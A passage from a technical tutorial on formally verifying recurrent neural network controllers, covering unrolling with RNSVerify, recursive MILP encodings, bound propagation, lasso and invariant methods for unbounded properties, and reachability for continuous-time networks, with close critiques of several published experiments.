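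The growth is cubic because RNSVerify adds a complete new unrolling for every step. The action at step 5 depends on five observations, so the tool adds a five-layer copy of the network, even though the four-layer copy for step 4 has already computed most of the same values. Eight steps therefore take 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies of the recurrent layer, and each copy also passes along the inputs that later layers will need.

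For a requirement about a single step, RNSVerify builds the constraints up to that step, adds the negated condition and runs the solver once. For a requirement of the form "$C_1$ until $C_2$, within $k$ steps", it loops over the steps. At each step, it adds the constraint that $C_2$ does not hold, which leaves only the paths that have not yet satisfied $C_2$. If no paths remain, the requirement is true. If any remaining path violates $C_1$, the requirement is false. Otherwise, the algorithm extends the remaining paths by one step and repeats. Any path that remains after step $k$ is a counterexample, because it did not satisfy $C_2$ in time.

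The printed algorithm uses the same loop bounds, "0 until $k$", for the "until" check and the single-step check, so one of them must be off by one. If the loop stops before $k$, the "until" check skips step $k$ and rejects a system that reaches its goal exactly on the deadline. If the loop includes $k$, the single-step check uses the step after the one it should.

### What the pendulum experiment proved

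Akintunde and colleagues tested RNSVerify on Pendulum-v0, a standard task in which a controller must keep a pendulum upright. Their controller could push with a force of $-1$ or $+1$. The pendulum started between 0 and π/64 to the right of vertical, moving right at a velocity between 0 and 0.3. After exactly $n$ steps, it had to be no more than ε to the left of vertical. They tested this requirement for four values of ε and for $n$ from 1 to 8.

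On an ordinary laptop processor, Input on Demand took at most 32 seconds in any of the 32 cases. At step 8 it took about 0.7 seconds for every ε, while Input on Start took between 240 and 693 seconds. Input on Demand was slower in five of the short cases, by at most 0.3 seconds, contrary to the paper's claim that it is faster in all cases.

For ε = π/70, about 0.045 radians, the tool also found a failing path that starts upright and at rest. The controller pushes left three times in a row, and the pendulum ends at $-0.046$ radians. The task's standard equations, with a time step of 0.05 seconds, give the same end point to within 0.001, so the piecewise-linear plant model did not cause this failure.

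The same equations help interpret the other results. The fastest way to fall left from the allowed starts is to begin upright and at rest and push left constantly. The table shows when that path crosses each limit and how long Input on Demand took at that step and the step before.

| Limit ε | First step at which constant pushing crosses it | Solving time one step earlier | Solving time at that step |
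|---|---|---|---|
| π/10 | 8 | 31.9 s | 0.69 s |
| π/30 | 5 | 5.36 s | 0.29 s |
| π/50 | 4 | 6.09 s | 0.18 s |
| π/70 | 3 | 0.25 s | 0.13 s |

In every row, the solving time drops at the step where a violation first becomes physically possible. This suggests that the network kept pushing left and that the solver found a counterexample at that step. Finding one bad path is usually quicker than ruling out all of them. At earlier steps, no controller limited to these two forces could have violated the requirement, so the proofs for those steps are correct but would also hold for an untrained network.

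This is easy to miss when the check outputs only "true". A quick test is to replace the controller with one that can choose any allowed action at each step, then run the check again. If the requirement still holds, the proof depends on the plant and the starting set, not on the controller. The experiment is therefore better evidence about solving times than about the controller's quality, and its eight steps cover only 0.4 seconds of motion.

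### One copy per step

Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, removed the repeated copies with a recursive MILP, which keeps the variables for the hidden state at each step and uses them to define the next hidden state. Each step therefore adds one copy of the network and one of the plant, as in the cart example, so eight steps need eight copies of the recurrent layer instead of 36. To check one more step, the verifier adds constraints to the existing problem rather than building a new one.

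The recursive form also handles networks with several recurrent layers and plants with uncertain behaviour. The 2023 paper is a short abstract without experiments, so the evidence on speed comes from its successor.

In that successor, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) prove that the number of variables grows at most linearly with the number of steps. Their method also allows a set of initial hidden states, whereas RNSVerify always starts from zero. The solving time can still grow exponentially, because each undetermined ReLU adds a binary variable.

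### Bounds first, then the exact search

The 2025 method reduces that number by computing bounds before it builds the MILP. Bound propagation through time starts with a box containing all initial plant states and hidden states. It propagates the box through the controller and the plant to get a box for the next step, and repeats this up to the horizon. If the last box satisfies the requirement, the check finishes without a MILP.

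Testing a box against a linear requirement $c \cdot x \le d$ takes some care. The algorithm as printed evaluates $c \cdot x$ at two opposite corners, the one with all the lower bounds and the one with all the upper bounds. That is enough only if all the coefficients have the same sign. Suppose the requirement is $x_1 - x_2 \le 0.5$ and both variables lie between 0 and 1. Both tested corners give 0, so the algorithm would report "true", but the corner $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ gives 1. A sound test uses the worst corner, taking the upper bound where the coefficient is positive and the lower bound where it is negative:

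$$\sum_i \max(c_i \ell_i,\; c_i u_i) \le d$$

where $\ell_i$ and $u_i$ are the bounds on $x_i$.

If the method cannot prove the requirement from the boxes, it uses them to simplify the MILP. Wherever the boxes imply that a ReLU's input has a fixed sign, it replaces the ReLU with its input or with 0. Although this step does not split anything, Hosseini and colleagues call it adaptive splitting.

The small network from the first section shows the effect. Its output is always 0, but interval bounds allow values up to 3 at step 3 and so leave the requirement $z \le 2$ undecided. The network computes

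$$z_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + z_{t-1}\big)$$

from inputs between 0 and 1. (The paper writes at one point that the requirement amounts to $z \le 3$. That is a misprint, since the intervals would already prove it.)

A full encoding of three steps has nine ReLUs and nine binary variables. But $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0 and 2, so the middle ReLU always leaves its input unchanged. Removing it from each step leaves six binary variables and reduces the possible combinations from 512 to 64.

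This requirement can be proved without an exact search. Replacing each remaining ReLU with its triangle relaxation shows that $z$ is at most 0.5, 1 and 1.5 at the three steps, which proves $z \le 2$ without any binary variables. The relaxation keeps the link between the two inner ReLUs through their shared inputs, which intervals lose. It therefore makes sense to try intervals first, then a linear relaxation, and to use exact search only for properties that are still unproved.

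### The Lunar Lander comparison

To measure the effect of these changes, Hosseini and colleagues trained a controller with two recurrent layers of 32 units for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags in uncertain wind. At each step, the controller fires one of three engines or does nothing. The requirement was that the craft's tilt should be below a limit after exactly $t$ steps. All three methods ran on a 16-core workstation, and Hosseini and colleagues stopped each run after 10,000 seconds. These are the times for a limit of π/30, or 6 degrees:

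| Steps | RNSVerify | Recursive MILP | Recursive MILP with bounds and adaptive splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 s | 5.8 s | under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 414 s | 26 s | 0.2 s |
| 5 | 8,649 s | 78 s | 50 s |
| 8 | timeout | 336 s | 193 s |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392 s | 396 s |

The larger gain comes from dropping the repeated unrolling. At five steps, recursive MILP alone is 111 times as fast as RNSVerify, and the bounds make it another 1.5 times as fast. The paper reports that adaptive splitting gives a speed-up of "around an order of magnitude" at larger numbers of steps, but in its results the factor at steps 8 to 10 is between 1.4 and 4.1 across all three tilt limits.

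Checking with bounds alone takes almost no time, but it works only for the first few steps. In this column, bounds settled each of the first three steps in at most 0.2 seconds. At step 4 they were too loose, and the exact search took 33 seconds.

At step 3, bounds alone reportedly proved the limit of π/30 (6 degrees) but not the looser limits of π/20 (9 degrees) and π/10 (18 degrees). This cannot be right, because any bound that keeps the tilt below 6 degrees also keeps it below 9 and 18. The columns in the results may be in the wrong order, or a marker may be misplaced. The comparison between methods does not depend on this, because the times for the three limits are similar. At ten steps, they range from 1,392 to 2,241 seconds without bounds and from 396 to 553 seconds with them.

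The simulator runs at 50 steps per second by default, so ten steps last a fifth of a second, and a proof about the tilt at that moment establishes very little about the landing.

### Several agents and nested formulas

The 2025 method also works for several networks acting at once. In the Simple Spread task, two or four agents move around a square and should cover an equal number of landmarks. Each agent had its own network with two recurrent layers of eight units, and could start anywhere in the square. The method checked the two nested formulas from the previous section. One requires the first agent to reach a landmark and stay there, and the other requires it to keep returning to one. Bounds alone settled none of the cases, and the solving time grew almost exponentially as $t$ rose to 9.

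Several things make this test hard. Each formula nests two operators with a horizon of $t$, so $t = 9$ means a path of 18 steps. Four agents have 64 recurrent units in total, as many as the Lunar Lander controller. The starting set is the whole square, which leaves many ReLUs undetermined from the first step.

The formula also needs binary variables. Here, "close to a landmark" means that the horizontal and vertical distances sum to at most 0.1, which takes four linear inequalities to express. The agent is away from the landmark when at least one of these inequalities fails, and the solver needs binary variables to select which one. With four landmarks, it makes four such selections for every step at which the agent is away from all of them. Counting only the network's neurons therefore underestimates the computation required when the formula contains many alternatives.

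### Exact sets and later tools

Zhang and Xu avoid unrolling in a different way, by computing the exact reachable set at each step as a hybrid zonotope, a set described by linear equations in continuous and binary variables. This representation keeps the link between each state and the starting state that led to it. Each undetermined ReLU adds one binary variable, so the problem is still difficult, but the method makes the difficulty easy to see and control.

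In one example, an RNN with four units models two carts joined by springs, and another with eight units controls them. From step 1 to step 5, these 12 units amount to 48 ReLUs. Only nine are undetermined, so there are at most 512 combinations to consider, compared with $2^{48}$ for a naive encoding.

The user can also set a limit on the number of binary variables. The method then ranks all undetermined ReLUs, across every layer and step, by the area of their triangles, $-lu/2$. It encodes those with the largest triangles exactly and relaxes the rest. With a limit of two instead of nine, the resulting sets were larger but still contained the exact ones. A proof found with a low limit is as valid as one from the exact method, so it makes sense to start low and raise the limit only if the result is "unknown".

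Zhang and Xu also compute the sets backwards. Given an unsafe region, they find every starting state from which the system is in that region at step 5. Unlike a single counterexample, this shows how much of the starting set leads to failure. The method checks whether the system avoids a region, but it does not evaluate temporal formulas. The paper gives no solving times, so the method's speed is hard to compare with that of recursive MILP.

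The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) lists NNV 2.0, a general-purpose reachability toolbox that added support for RNNs in 2023. But a tool that supports RNNs may not support them in a closed loop. Zhang and Xu note that earlier set-based methods for RNNs, which use star sets, do not cover the feedback between controller and plant. Before choosing a tool, it is worth checking that it accepts a recurrent network and a plant together.

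### What drives the cost

According to Zhang and Xu, the number of undetermined ReLUs depends on the size of the starting set, the size of the network and the number of steps. In the pendulum results, solving time also seems to depend on how close the worst path comes to the limit. At step 3, the pendulum could be at most 0.046 radians to the left. With the same network and number of steps, Input on Demand needed 0.25 seconds to prove that this was within π/10, 1.1 seconds for π/30 and 6.1 seconds for π/50. When the limit is close, a rough relaxation no longer rules out a violation, so the solver has to branch more. A slightly looser requirement may therefore be much faster to prove, provided that it is still strict enough to be useful.

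Splitting the starting set is often the simplest remedy. In the cart example, both ReLUs are undetermined when the cart starts anywhere between 0 and 1. If it starts between 0 and 0.5, both are always off. If it starts between 0.5 and 1, both are always on, which the verifier can establish if its bounds track linear expressions and not just intervals. The verifier can then run two checks without binary variables instead of one check with two binary variables. The checks are independent, so they can run in parallel, and a failed check identifies which part of the starting set causes the problem. However, the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of variables split, so it is best to split only the few that affect the most ReLUs.

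How hard the check is depends partly on choices made before training. A smaller recurrent layer means fewer ReLUs at every step. If the plant can tolerate slower control, a longer control interval lets the same number of steps cover more time. Recurrent weights that shrink differences between hidden states keep the bounds from widening, so more ReLUs have inputs of fixed sign in later steps. A controller that outputs a force directly avoids the extra binary variables needed to compare scores and pick the highest-scoring action.

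## Proving a property for all time

A proof over ten steps leaves the eleventh open. Suppose that one unit of a controller's memory grows by 0.001 at every step, and the controller pushes by the amount that this unit exceeds 1:

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1} + 0.001), \qquad \text{push}_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_t - 1)$$

Starting from $h_0 = 0$, the controller does nothing for 1,000 steps and starts pushing at step 1,001. A check of the first 1,000 steps would correctly prove that it never pushes during those steps, and nothing in their outputs would indicate that it is about to start. A controller that makes 50 decisions per second takes more than four million steps in a day, far too many for a solver to encode one by one. A guarantee for all time therefore needs an argument that covers infinitely many steps at once.

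### Why no algorithm can decide every case

Hosseini and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide every unbounded LTL formula for these systems. This is because a recurrent ReLU network can run a computer program, even though each step consists only of additions and ReLUs.

One way to see this is with a counter machine, a simple computer with two whole-number counters and a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from a counter, or jumps to another instruction if a counter is zero. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that such machines can compute anything an ordinary computer can.

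A network can store the two counters in its hidden state, along with one flag per line of the program. The flag $f_i$ is 1 if line $i$ is next and 0 otherwise. For a whole-number counter $c$, the expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-c)$ is 1 if $c = 0$ and 0 otherwise, so

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_5 + \mathrm{ReLU}(1-c) - 1\big)$$

is 1 exactly when line 5 is next and the counter is zero. With flags like this, the network can carry out one instruction per step. The formula "the flag of the stop line is always 0" then holds exactly when the program runs forever. An algorithm that could decide every such formula would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

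The problem remains undecidable even if the numbers stay within a fixed range, because the network can store a count $n$ as $2^{-n}$. Limiting their precision makes the problem decidable, since a network on a real computer has finitely many states, but ten 32-bit numbers already allow $2^{320}$ of them. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, covers the related result that no algorithm can decide in general whether an RNN accepts at least one input sequence.

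The theorem rules out a method that always works. Many particular networks are still easy to verify, and three partial methods cover different cases.

### What a bounded search can settle

Some verdicts about an infinite future need only finitely many steps. A single bad state refutes "always", and showing that every path reaches the goal within, say, 20 steps proves "eventually". The exact search of the previous section can establish both, but it cannot prove "always" or refute "eventually", because those verdicts depend on what happens after the search ends.

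Searching deeper will eventually expose any violation of an "always" property, given enough computing time. But it may never confirm an "eventually" property that holds, because there may be no deadline that every run meets. Suppose a cart starts at a position above 0 and at most 1, and its position doubles at every step. It always passes 1 eventually, but no deadline works for every start because the cart can begin arbitrarily close to 0.

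Hosseini and colleagues list the verdicts each method can return. Their list includes a fourth operator, release. The formula $\psi\,R\,\varphi$ requires $\varphi$ to hold up to and including the moment when $\psi$ first holds, or forever if $\psi$ never does.

| Method | Always $G\varphi$ | Eventually $F\varphi$ | Until $\psi\,U\varphi$ | Release $\psi\,R\varphi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded search | refute | prove | prove or refute | prove or refute |
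| Lasso | none | refute | refute | refute |
| Invariant | prove | refute | refute | prove |

Each entry means that the method succeeds on some formulas of that form. On others, it returns "unknown".

The lasso entry for release adds nothing to the entry above it. A violation of release is a path on which $\varphi$ fails before $\psi$ has ever held, and a bounded search can find that directly. The paper's argument uses separate searches for a lasso on which $\psi$ never holds and for a failure of $\varphi$. These searches could find two different paths, each of which satisfies the formula.

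### Lassos

Refuting "eventually" requires a path that never reaches the goal. A lasso is a finite path that avoids the goal and returns to an earlier state, so the system can repeat the same loop forever. Both the plant's state and the network's memory must return to their earlier values.

The algorithm by Hosseini and colleagues computes, for each step, the set of joint states that paths can reach without meeting the goal. If the sets for two different steps overlap, it reports that "eventually" is false. However, an overlap does not prove a violation. Suppose a system starts at 0 or 1 and moves from $x$ to $x+1$ at each step, with the goal $x \ge 10$. After one step it is at 1 or 2, so the two sets share the state 1 and the algorithm reports a violation. But the shared state comes from two different paths, one that starts at 1 and one that arrives there from 0. Neither path revisits a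 state, and both reach the goal.

The same false alarm can occur whenever a system moves less in one step than the width of its starting set, unless its memory distinguishes the moments before and after the step. The paper correctly defines a lasso as a single path, but its proof for the algorithm assumes that an overlap implies such a path exists.

The repair is simple in a recursive MILP, which already has variables for every step of one path. For two steps $s < t$, one adds the constraints

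$$x_s = x_t, \qquad h_s = h_t$$

and requires that the goal does not hold from step 0 to step $t$. In the example, $x_0 = x_0 + 1$ has no solution, so the false alarm disappears. The published conference version still has the overlap condition. Anyone who runs the accompanying tool, *Vern*, from the GitHub account mehini, should try it on a small example like this before trusting a refutation.

Even a correct lasso search misses many failures because the state never repeats. For example, if $x$ starts at 1 and halves at every step, it never reaches 0 and never repeats a value. Trained controllers often behave like this, approaching a resting point without reaching it. Solvers also accept equations that hold only within a small tolerance, so a reported loop may not close. In both cases, an invariant gives stronger evidence.

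### Invariants

An invariant is a set that contains every starting state and that the system never leaves. If every state in it satisfies a requirement, the requirement holds forever.

The small network from the first section has a very simple invariant, the set containing only 0. The network starts at $z = 0$, and if its output $z$ is 0 before a step, it is 0 afterwards. Checking one copy of the network therefore proves that $z$ is always 0, so $z \le 2$ holds at every step. Interval bounds could prove $z \le 2$ for only two steps.

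Usually the set is not so obvious. Hosseini and colleagues search for one in two ways. The first starts with the initial states and keeps adding the states reachable at the next step, until a step adds nothing new. The cart from the previous section shows how this works:

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(p_t + 0.5\,h_{t-1} - 0.5), \qquad p_{t+1} = p_t - h_t$$

It starts between 0 and 1 with an empty memory, and must never go below $-0.1$. If it starts at 0.5 or less, it never moves. If it starts further right, by an amount $d$ above 0.5, the joint state develops as follows:

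| Step | Position | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.5 + d$ | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | $d$ |
| 2 | $0.5 - 0.5d$ | $0.5d$ |
| 3 | $0.5 - 0.5d$ | 0 |

At step 3, every path has a position between 0 and 0.5 and an empty memory. These states were all in the starting set, so the search can stop. No position found along the way is below 0, which proves that the cart never overshoots. The same calculation also proves that the cart stays at 0.5 or less from step 3 on. Proofs that a system reaches a target and stays there often have this form. A bounded search shows that every path enters some set, and an invariant shows that none leaves it.

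The second search starts with the set of all states and repeatedly applies the system's step to it. After $k$ rounds, the resulting set contains every state the system can be in from step $k$ on, wherever it started. If that set satisfies the requirement, only the steps before $k$ need a separate check. This works for systems in which the effect of the starting state fades. It fails for the cart because a cart standing at $-5$ never moves, so $-5$ stays in the set.

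As printed, the algorithm checks the requirement starting at step 1, so the starting set must be checked separately. Its predecessor, by Hosseini and Lomuscio, tests whether the requirement itself describes an invariant, given all the actions the network might take. A positive answer is sound. Otherwise, the predecessor returns "False", but it should return "unknown" because a smaller invariant might still exist.

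Building an invariant by adding the states reached at each step may never end, even for a safe system. If $x$ halves at each step and starts at exactly 1, every step adds a new value. If $x$ can start anywhere from 0 to 1, the values after one step lie between 0 and 1/2, which the starting set already contains, so the search ends immediately. A larger starting set can therefore make a proof for all time easier, even though it makes a bounded check harder.

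A rough invariant for the hidden state often takes no work to find. The outputs of a plain tanh layer always lie between $-1$ and 1, so the verifier can ignore the history and allow any values in that range. If the plant stays safe for all of them, the proof is complete. This is quick to try, although the grid experiment by Marzari and Marchesini suggests that it will often produce false alarms.

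### The cart-pole and pendulum experiments

Hosseini and colleagues tested the invariant search on cart-pole, a simulated cart that balances a hinged pole by pushing left or right at every step. The cart starts at the centre with the pole vertical. The pole's angle must always stay below a limit, and the cart must always stay within one unit of the centre. They searched to depth 9, with the same time limit as for Lunar Lander. The numbers in brackets are the depths at which the search ended:

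| Recurrent layers | Limit π/40 (4.5°) | π/30 (6°) | π/20 (9°) | π/10 (18°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 16 units | refuted, 2.7 s (2) | refuted, 2.3 s (1) | refuted, 2.0 s (1) | refuted, 2.3 s (1) |
| One of 32 units | proved, 41.3 s (3) | timeout | ended, 7,571 s (8) | timeout |
| Two of 16 units | proved, 9.8 s (1) | proved, 5.3 s (1) | proved, 9.3 s (1) | proved, 11.7 s (2) |

According to the paper, the two-layer policy keeps the pole balanced indefinitely, while the policy with a single layer of 16 units fails at every limit. These would be the first such results for recurrent controllers, but the table has several problems.

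The columns seem to be in reverse order. A proof that the 32-unit policy stays below 4.5 degrees would also prove the other three limits, yet two of those runs timed out. The run that ended at depth 8 found no invariant, which means a refutation under the algorithm's rules. A pole that exceeds 18 degrees at step 1 also exceeds 4.5 degrees at step 1, but the search refuted the tighter limit only at step 2. Reversing the column headings removes these contradictions and would also explain why bounds alone proved only the tightest limit at step 3 of the Lunar Lander experiment.

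The refutations happen in too few steps to be possible in the standard simulator, whose steps last 0.02 seconds. A pole starting from rest can tilt by only about 0.3 degrees in two steps and about 12 degrees in nine, even if the cart is pushed the same way throughout, so it cannot exceed an 18-degree limit within the search depth. If the pole could start with a fast spin, it could exceed the limit at step 1 or 2, but no controller could prevent that, and the two-layer policy would fail too.

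Three of the two-layer proofs came from shrinking the whole state space, at depth 1. At that depth, the algorithm as printed tests the full space, which includes states that violate the requirement because the cart is 4.8 units from the centre. One more step would not help, since a stationary cart at 4.8 is still there a step later.

Either the plant model differs greatly from the standard simulator, perhaps by using much longer time steps, or the table has errors beyond the column order. The experiment is some evidence that an invariant search can finish quickly on small recurrent controllers, but it is not good evidence that this policy balances the standard cart-pole forever.

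In the second experiment, a pendulum had to eventually reach an upright position, within a height tolerance between 0.01 and 0.15. The search went to depth 20, and bounds alone settled none of the cases. Runs took between 32 and 183 seconds with one layer of ten units, and between 2,156 and 6,903 seconds with 20 units. With two layers of ten, only the run with the loosest tolerance finished, after 8,626 seconds, and the other three timed out.

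The paper describes the ten-unit policy as the worst of the three, which suggests that its runs ended in refutations. If so, those refutations depend on the lasso condition and need a replay of the actual path. A proof of "eventually" at this depth would depend heavily on the starting set, which the paper describes only as an uncertain position. The standard pendulum's motor is too weak to lift it directly from rest at the bottom, so it has to swing back and forth first, which takes longer than the one second that twenty steps last.

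### Bounds that grow with time

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, had already used invariants to check long but finite sequences without copying the network for every step. Their networks classify a signal and have no plant in the loop.

Their example is a single neuron that adds each input to its memory:

$$v_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(v_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad -3 \le x_t \le 3, \qquad v_0 = 0$$

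The task is to show that the output stays below 16 for five steps. The method starts from the guess that the memory before step $t$ is at most $3(t-1)$. The guess is true at step 1, when the memory is 0. If it is true at step $t$, the new value is at most $3(t-1) + 3 = 3t$, which is the guessed bound for step $t+1$. The guess therefore holds at every step.

The verifier can now cut the recurrent connection and treat the memory as an input that obeys this bound, and the time $t$ as another input between 1 and 5. The result is a feedforward network the size of a single step, and its output is at most 15. A standard feedforward verifier can check both whether the bound is an invariant and whether it implies the property.

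The method finds the slope of the bound, which is 3 here, by binary search. If it cannot prove the bound, it tries a larger slope, and if the bound is true but too weak to prove the property, it tries a smaller one. When a layer has several memory units, changing one unit's slope can invalidate the proof of another unit's bound, so a MILP solver chooses all the slopes together.

Jacoby and colleagues tested the method on six speaker-recognition networks with about 220 neurons each. Most neurons have no memory, and each network has one or two recurrent layers of two, four or eight units. They checked whether changing every input value by up to 0.01 could make the second-ranked speaker overtake the first after 2 to 20 steps. The tool proved that this was impossible in 1,919 of 2,850 cases, with a median time of 5.4 seconds. The other 931 cases were inconclusive. On a smaller network, it verified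 a sequence of 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify, the unrolling tool, had not finished after 24 hours.

The tool is fast because its invariant is very simple, but the resulting bound can be loose. Suppose a memory unit jumps to 2 at the first step and stays there. The line has to start at 0, so its slope must be at least 2, and even the tightest line allows values up to 38 before step 20. This looseness is why the tool proved fewer cases for longer sequences. If a unit multiplies its memory by 1.5 and can also receive positive input, no slope works beyond the first few steps.

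The method also bounds each unit separately, so it cannot use a relationship such as "these two units are never both large". Jacoby and colleagues cite work from the same period by Zhang and colleagues that computes polytope invariants, whose linear constraints can involve several units at once. The basic method handles requirements that the same condition hold at every step up to a fixed horizon, and Jacoby and colleagues describe an extension for some other requirements. The method does not cover nested formulas such as "reach the target and stay there", and a failed proof does not supply a counterexample.

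### Proving progress

In the table of methods, only a bounded search can prove "eventually", and it needs a common deadline short enough to check. General verification has another way, which Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues explain in *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, a paper on hardware. They say that proving a system reaches its goal requires a measure of progress. For a robot, this could be its distance from the target. If every step outside the target reduces the distance by at least 10 centimetres, the robot must arrive, and the verifier needs to check only one step. If this holds from every state the robot can reach, the robot also keeps returning to the target after leaving it.

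For a recurrent controller, distance alone often fails as a measure. A robot that has to visit A before B may move away from B to reach A, and its hidden state records that it has not yet visited A. The measure must then also depend on the hidden state, which makes it harder to find.

*Model checking RNNs with modal µ-calculus*, a 2020 poster by Aoshima and Usui, proposes a more general approach. The modal µ-calculus includes LTL and can also express requirements such as "every third step". The proposed algorithm would work backwards from the formula to find all hidden states that can lead to a violation, then check whether the initial state is among them. It would represent these states with constrained zonotopes, which are sets defined by linear equations over bounded variables. Aoshima and Usui had not implemented the algorithm. Constrained zonotopes cannot represent the multiplications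 in LSTM and GRU gates, and the backward computation may never end, since each round can add more states.

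## Checking a network that runs in continuous time

The methods of the last two sections work step by step, but the state of a continuous-time recurrent network (CTRNN) changes continuously. The verifier has to enclose the infinitely many values that the state passes through between any two moments, for every allowed initial state.

### One short interval after another

For example, suppose $x' = -0.2x$, and $x$ starts anywhere between −1 and 1. Every solution has the form $x_0 e^{-0.2t}$, but the tool does not use this formula. It advances in short intervals, here half a second long, and does two calculations for each.

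It first finds a rough range that no solution can leave during the interval. Suppose the range is $[-b, b]$. Inside it, $x$ changes at a rate of at most $0.2b$, so $x$ moves at most $0.1b$ in half a second. No solution can therefore leave the range if $1 + 0.1b \le b$, which holds for $b = 1.12$.

The tool then computes a tighter bound for the end of the interval. With $f(x) = -0.2x$, Taylor's theorem gives

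$$x(0.5) = x_0 + 0.5\,f(x_0) + \tfrac{0.5^2}{2}\,f'(\xi)\,f(\xi)$$

where $\xi$ is some unknown value that the solution takes during the interval. The rough range contains $\xi$, so the last term is at most 0.0056 in size, and

$$x(0.5) = 0.9\,x_0 + e, \qquad |e| \le 0.0056$$

This puts $x$ between −0.9056 and 0.9056, and the exact limit is 0.9048. The next interval starts from the new range. After 20 intervals, or 10 seconds, the bound is 0.138 and the exact limit is 0.135.

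An ordinary simulation uses similar formulas, but it estimates the error $e$ instead of bounding it. A strict proof also has to account for the computer's rounding error. Geretti (2023) describes DynIbex, a library that handles both kinds of error.

The order of the arithmetic also matters. If interval arithmetic treats the first two terms separately, it adds $[-1, 1]$ and $[-0.1, 0.1]$ to get $[-1.1, 1.1]$, which wrongly allows a state at 1 to move outwards. After 10 seconds the bound would exceed 7, although every solution shrinks.

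### Wrapping, stiffness and dimension

With two or more variables, enclosing the set in a box loses further precision. For example, a point that follows $x' = -y$ and $y' = x$ circles the origin. If its possible starts form a small upright square, then after an eighth of a turn the square stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. If the tool continues from that box, the next eighth of a turn widens it again. After a full turn, the box is 16 times as wide as the original square, although the true set is back where it began. This growth is called the wrapping effect. Shorter intervals make it worse here, because the tool draws a new box more often. As the intervals shrink toward zero, the growth per turn approaches a factor of $e^{2\pi}$, about 535.

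Stiffness means that some parts of a system change much faster than others. The condition on $b$ above has a solution only if the decay rate times the interval length is below 1. A neuron with a decay rate of 1,000 per second therefore needs intervals shorter than a millisecond. Covering 10 seconds takes more than 10,000 intervals, even if the neuron settles almost immediately and hardly changes afterward. More elaborate enclosures can allow longer intervals, but each enclosure requires more computation.

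Computation time also grows with the number of state variables. The error term involves second derivatives, and a system with $n$ variables has $n^3$ of them, or 125 for five variables and 1,728 for twelve. In *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022), Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues timed four methods on models of a damped oscillator. The fastest took 34 seconds with two variables, 146 with three and 441 with four. The other three exceeded the two-hour limit with four variables.

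Linear equations mostly avoid these problems because a matrix formula gives their exact solution. In the same study, checking an image classifier with a linear differential equation in 2,704 variables took about 18 minutes per image.

### Zonotopes and Taylor models

A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding a list of vectors, called generators, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. The generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) make an upright square centred on the origin. The tool can rotate or stretch a zonotope exactly by transforming its centre and generators, so the circling square stays a square of the same size. For a nonlinear equation, the tool uses a linear approximation near the centre, bounds the approximation error over the interval, and adds that bound as new generators. The list grows with every interval, so the tool regularly replaces many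 generators with a few larger ones, which loses some precision. The tutorial in NNV's *Neural ODEs* limits the "order" to 20, which normally means 20 generators per dimension. Zonotopes are always convex and symmetric, so they fit poorly once a nonlinear equation has bent the set.

A Taylor model represents the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval for the error. The result $0.9x_0 + e$ above is a Taylor model of degree 1. Because the polynomial still refers to $x_0$, the tool can trace each state back to its start, and higher degrees can describe curved sets. However, the number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of starting variables. For each state variable, a full polynomial of degree 5 has 252 coefficients with five starting variables and 6,188 with twelve. Tools therefore move small terms into the error interval.

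### The two benchmarks of 2018

Musau and Johnson proposed two CTRNNs as test problems. The first imitates a fixed-point attractor, a system that settles at the same point from every start:

$$x_1' = -0.2\,x_1, \qquad x_2' = -0.3\,x_2$$

The network has two output neurons with states $x = (x_1, x_2)$ and three hidden neurons with states $h$:

$$x' = -\tfrac{1}{\tau}x + A\tanh(h), \qquad h' = -\tfrac{1}{\tau}h + BA\tanh(h), \qquad \tau = 10^6$$

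Adam Trischler and colleagues trained a feedforward network by backpropagation on 40 seconds of motion, then converted it into a recurrent one. The recurrent network starts at $x(0) = q$ and $h(0) = Bq + \theta$, where $q$ is the attractor's starting point and $\theta$ is a vector of biases. Musau and Johnson simulated it for 20 seconds from each of 100 starts with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and it stayed within 0.00957 of the attractor.

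The second network imitates a driven, damped pendulum, a 2-kilogram mass on a 1-metre rod:

$$2\varphi'' + \varphi' + 2g\sin\varphi = I(t)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the angle, $g$ the gravitational acceleration and $I(t)$ the driving signal. The network has five neurons and no biases:

$$u' = -\tfrac{1}{\tau}u + Wf(u) + \Gamma I(t)$$

The vector $\Gamma$ sets how strongly the signal drives each neuron. A. Delgado and colleagues trained the network on the pendulum's response to 20 seconds of random input. In simulations with sine-wave inputs, the largest error was 0.00216. The paper gives $W$, $\Gamma$ and the starting state but not $\tau$ or the activation function $f$ for this network, so anyone rebuilding it needs the model files.

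Musau and Johnson tried to compute reachable sets for both networks with two existing tools: Flow*, which uses Taylor models, and C2E2, which builds enclosures around simulated paths. Neither tool could handle the networks. The paper does not report the settings or starting sets, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure came from the networks and how much from the tools' setup.

### The attractor network really has two variables

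The attractor network looks five-dimensional, but its hidden states contain nothing that its outputs do not. Multiplying the equation for $x$ by $B$ and subtracting it from the equation for $h$ gives

$$(h - Bx)' = -\tfrac{1}{\tau}(h - Bx), \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = Bx + \theta e^{-t/\tau}$$

The time constant of $10^6$ seconds is more than eleven days, and the exponential falls by only 0.002% in 20 seconds. The whole network therefore reduces to an equation in two variables:

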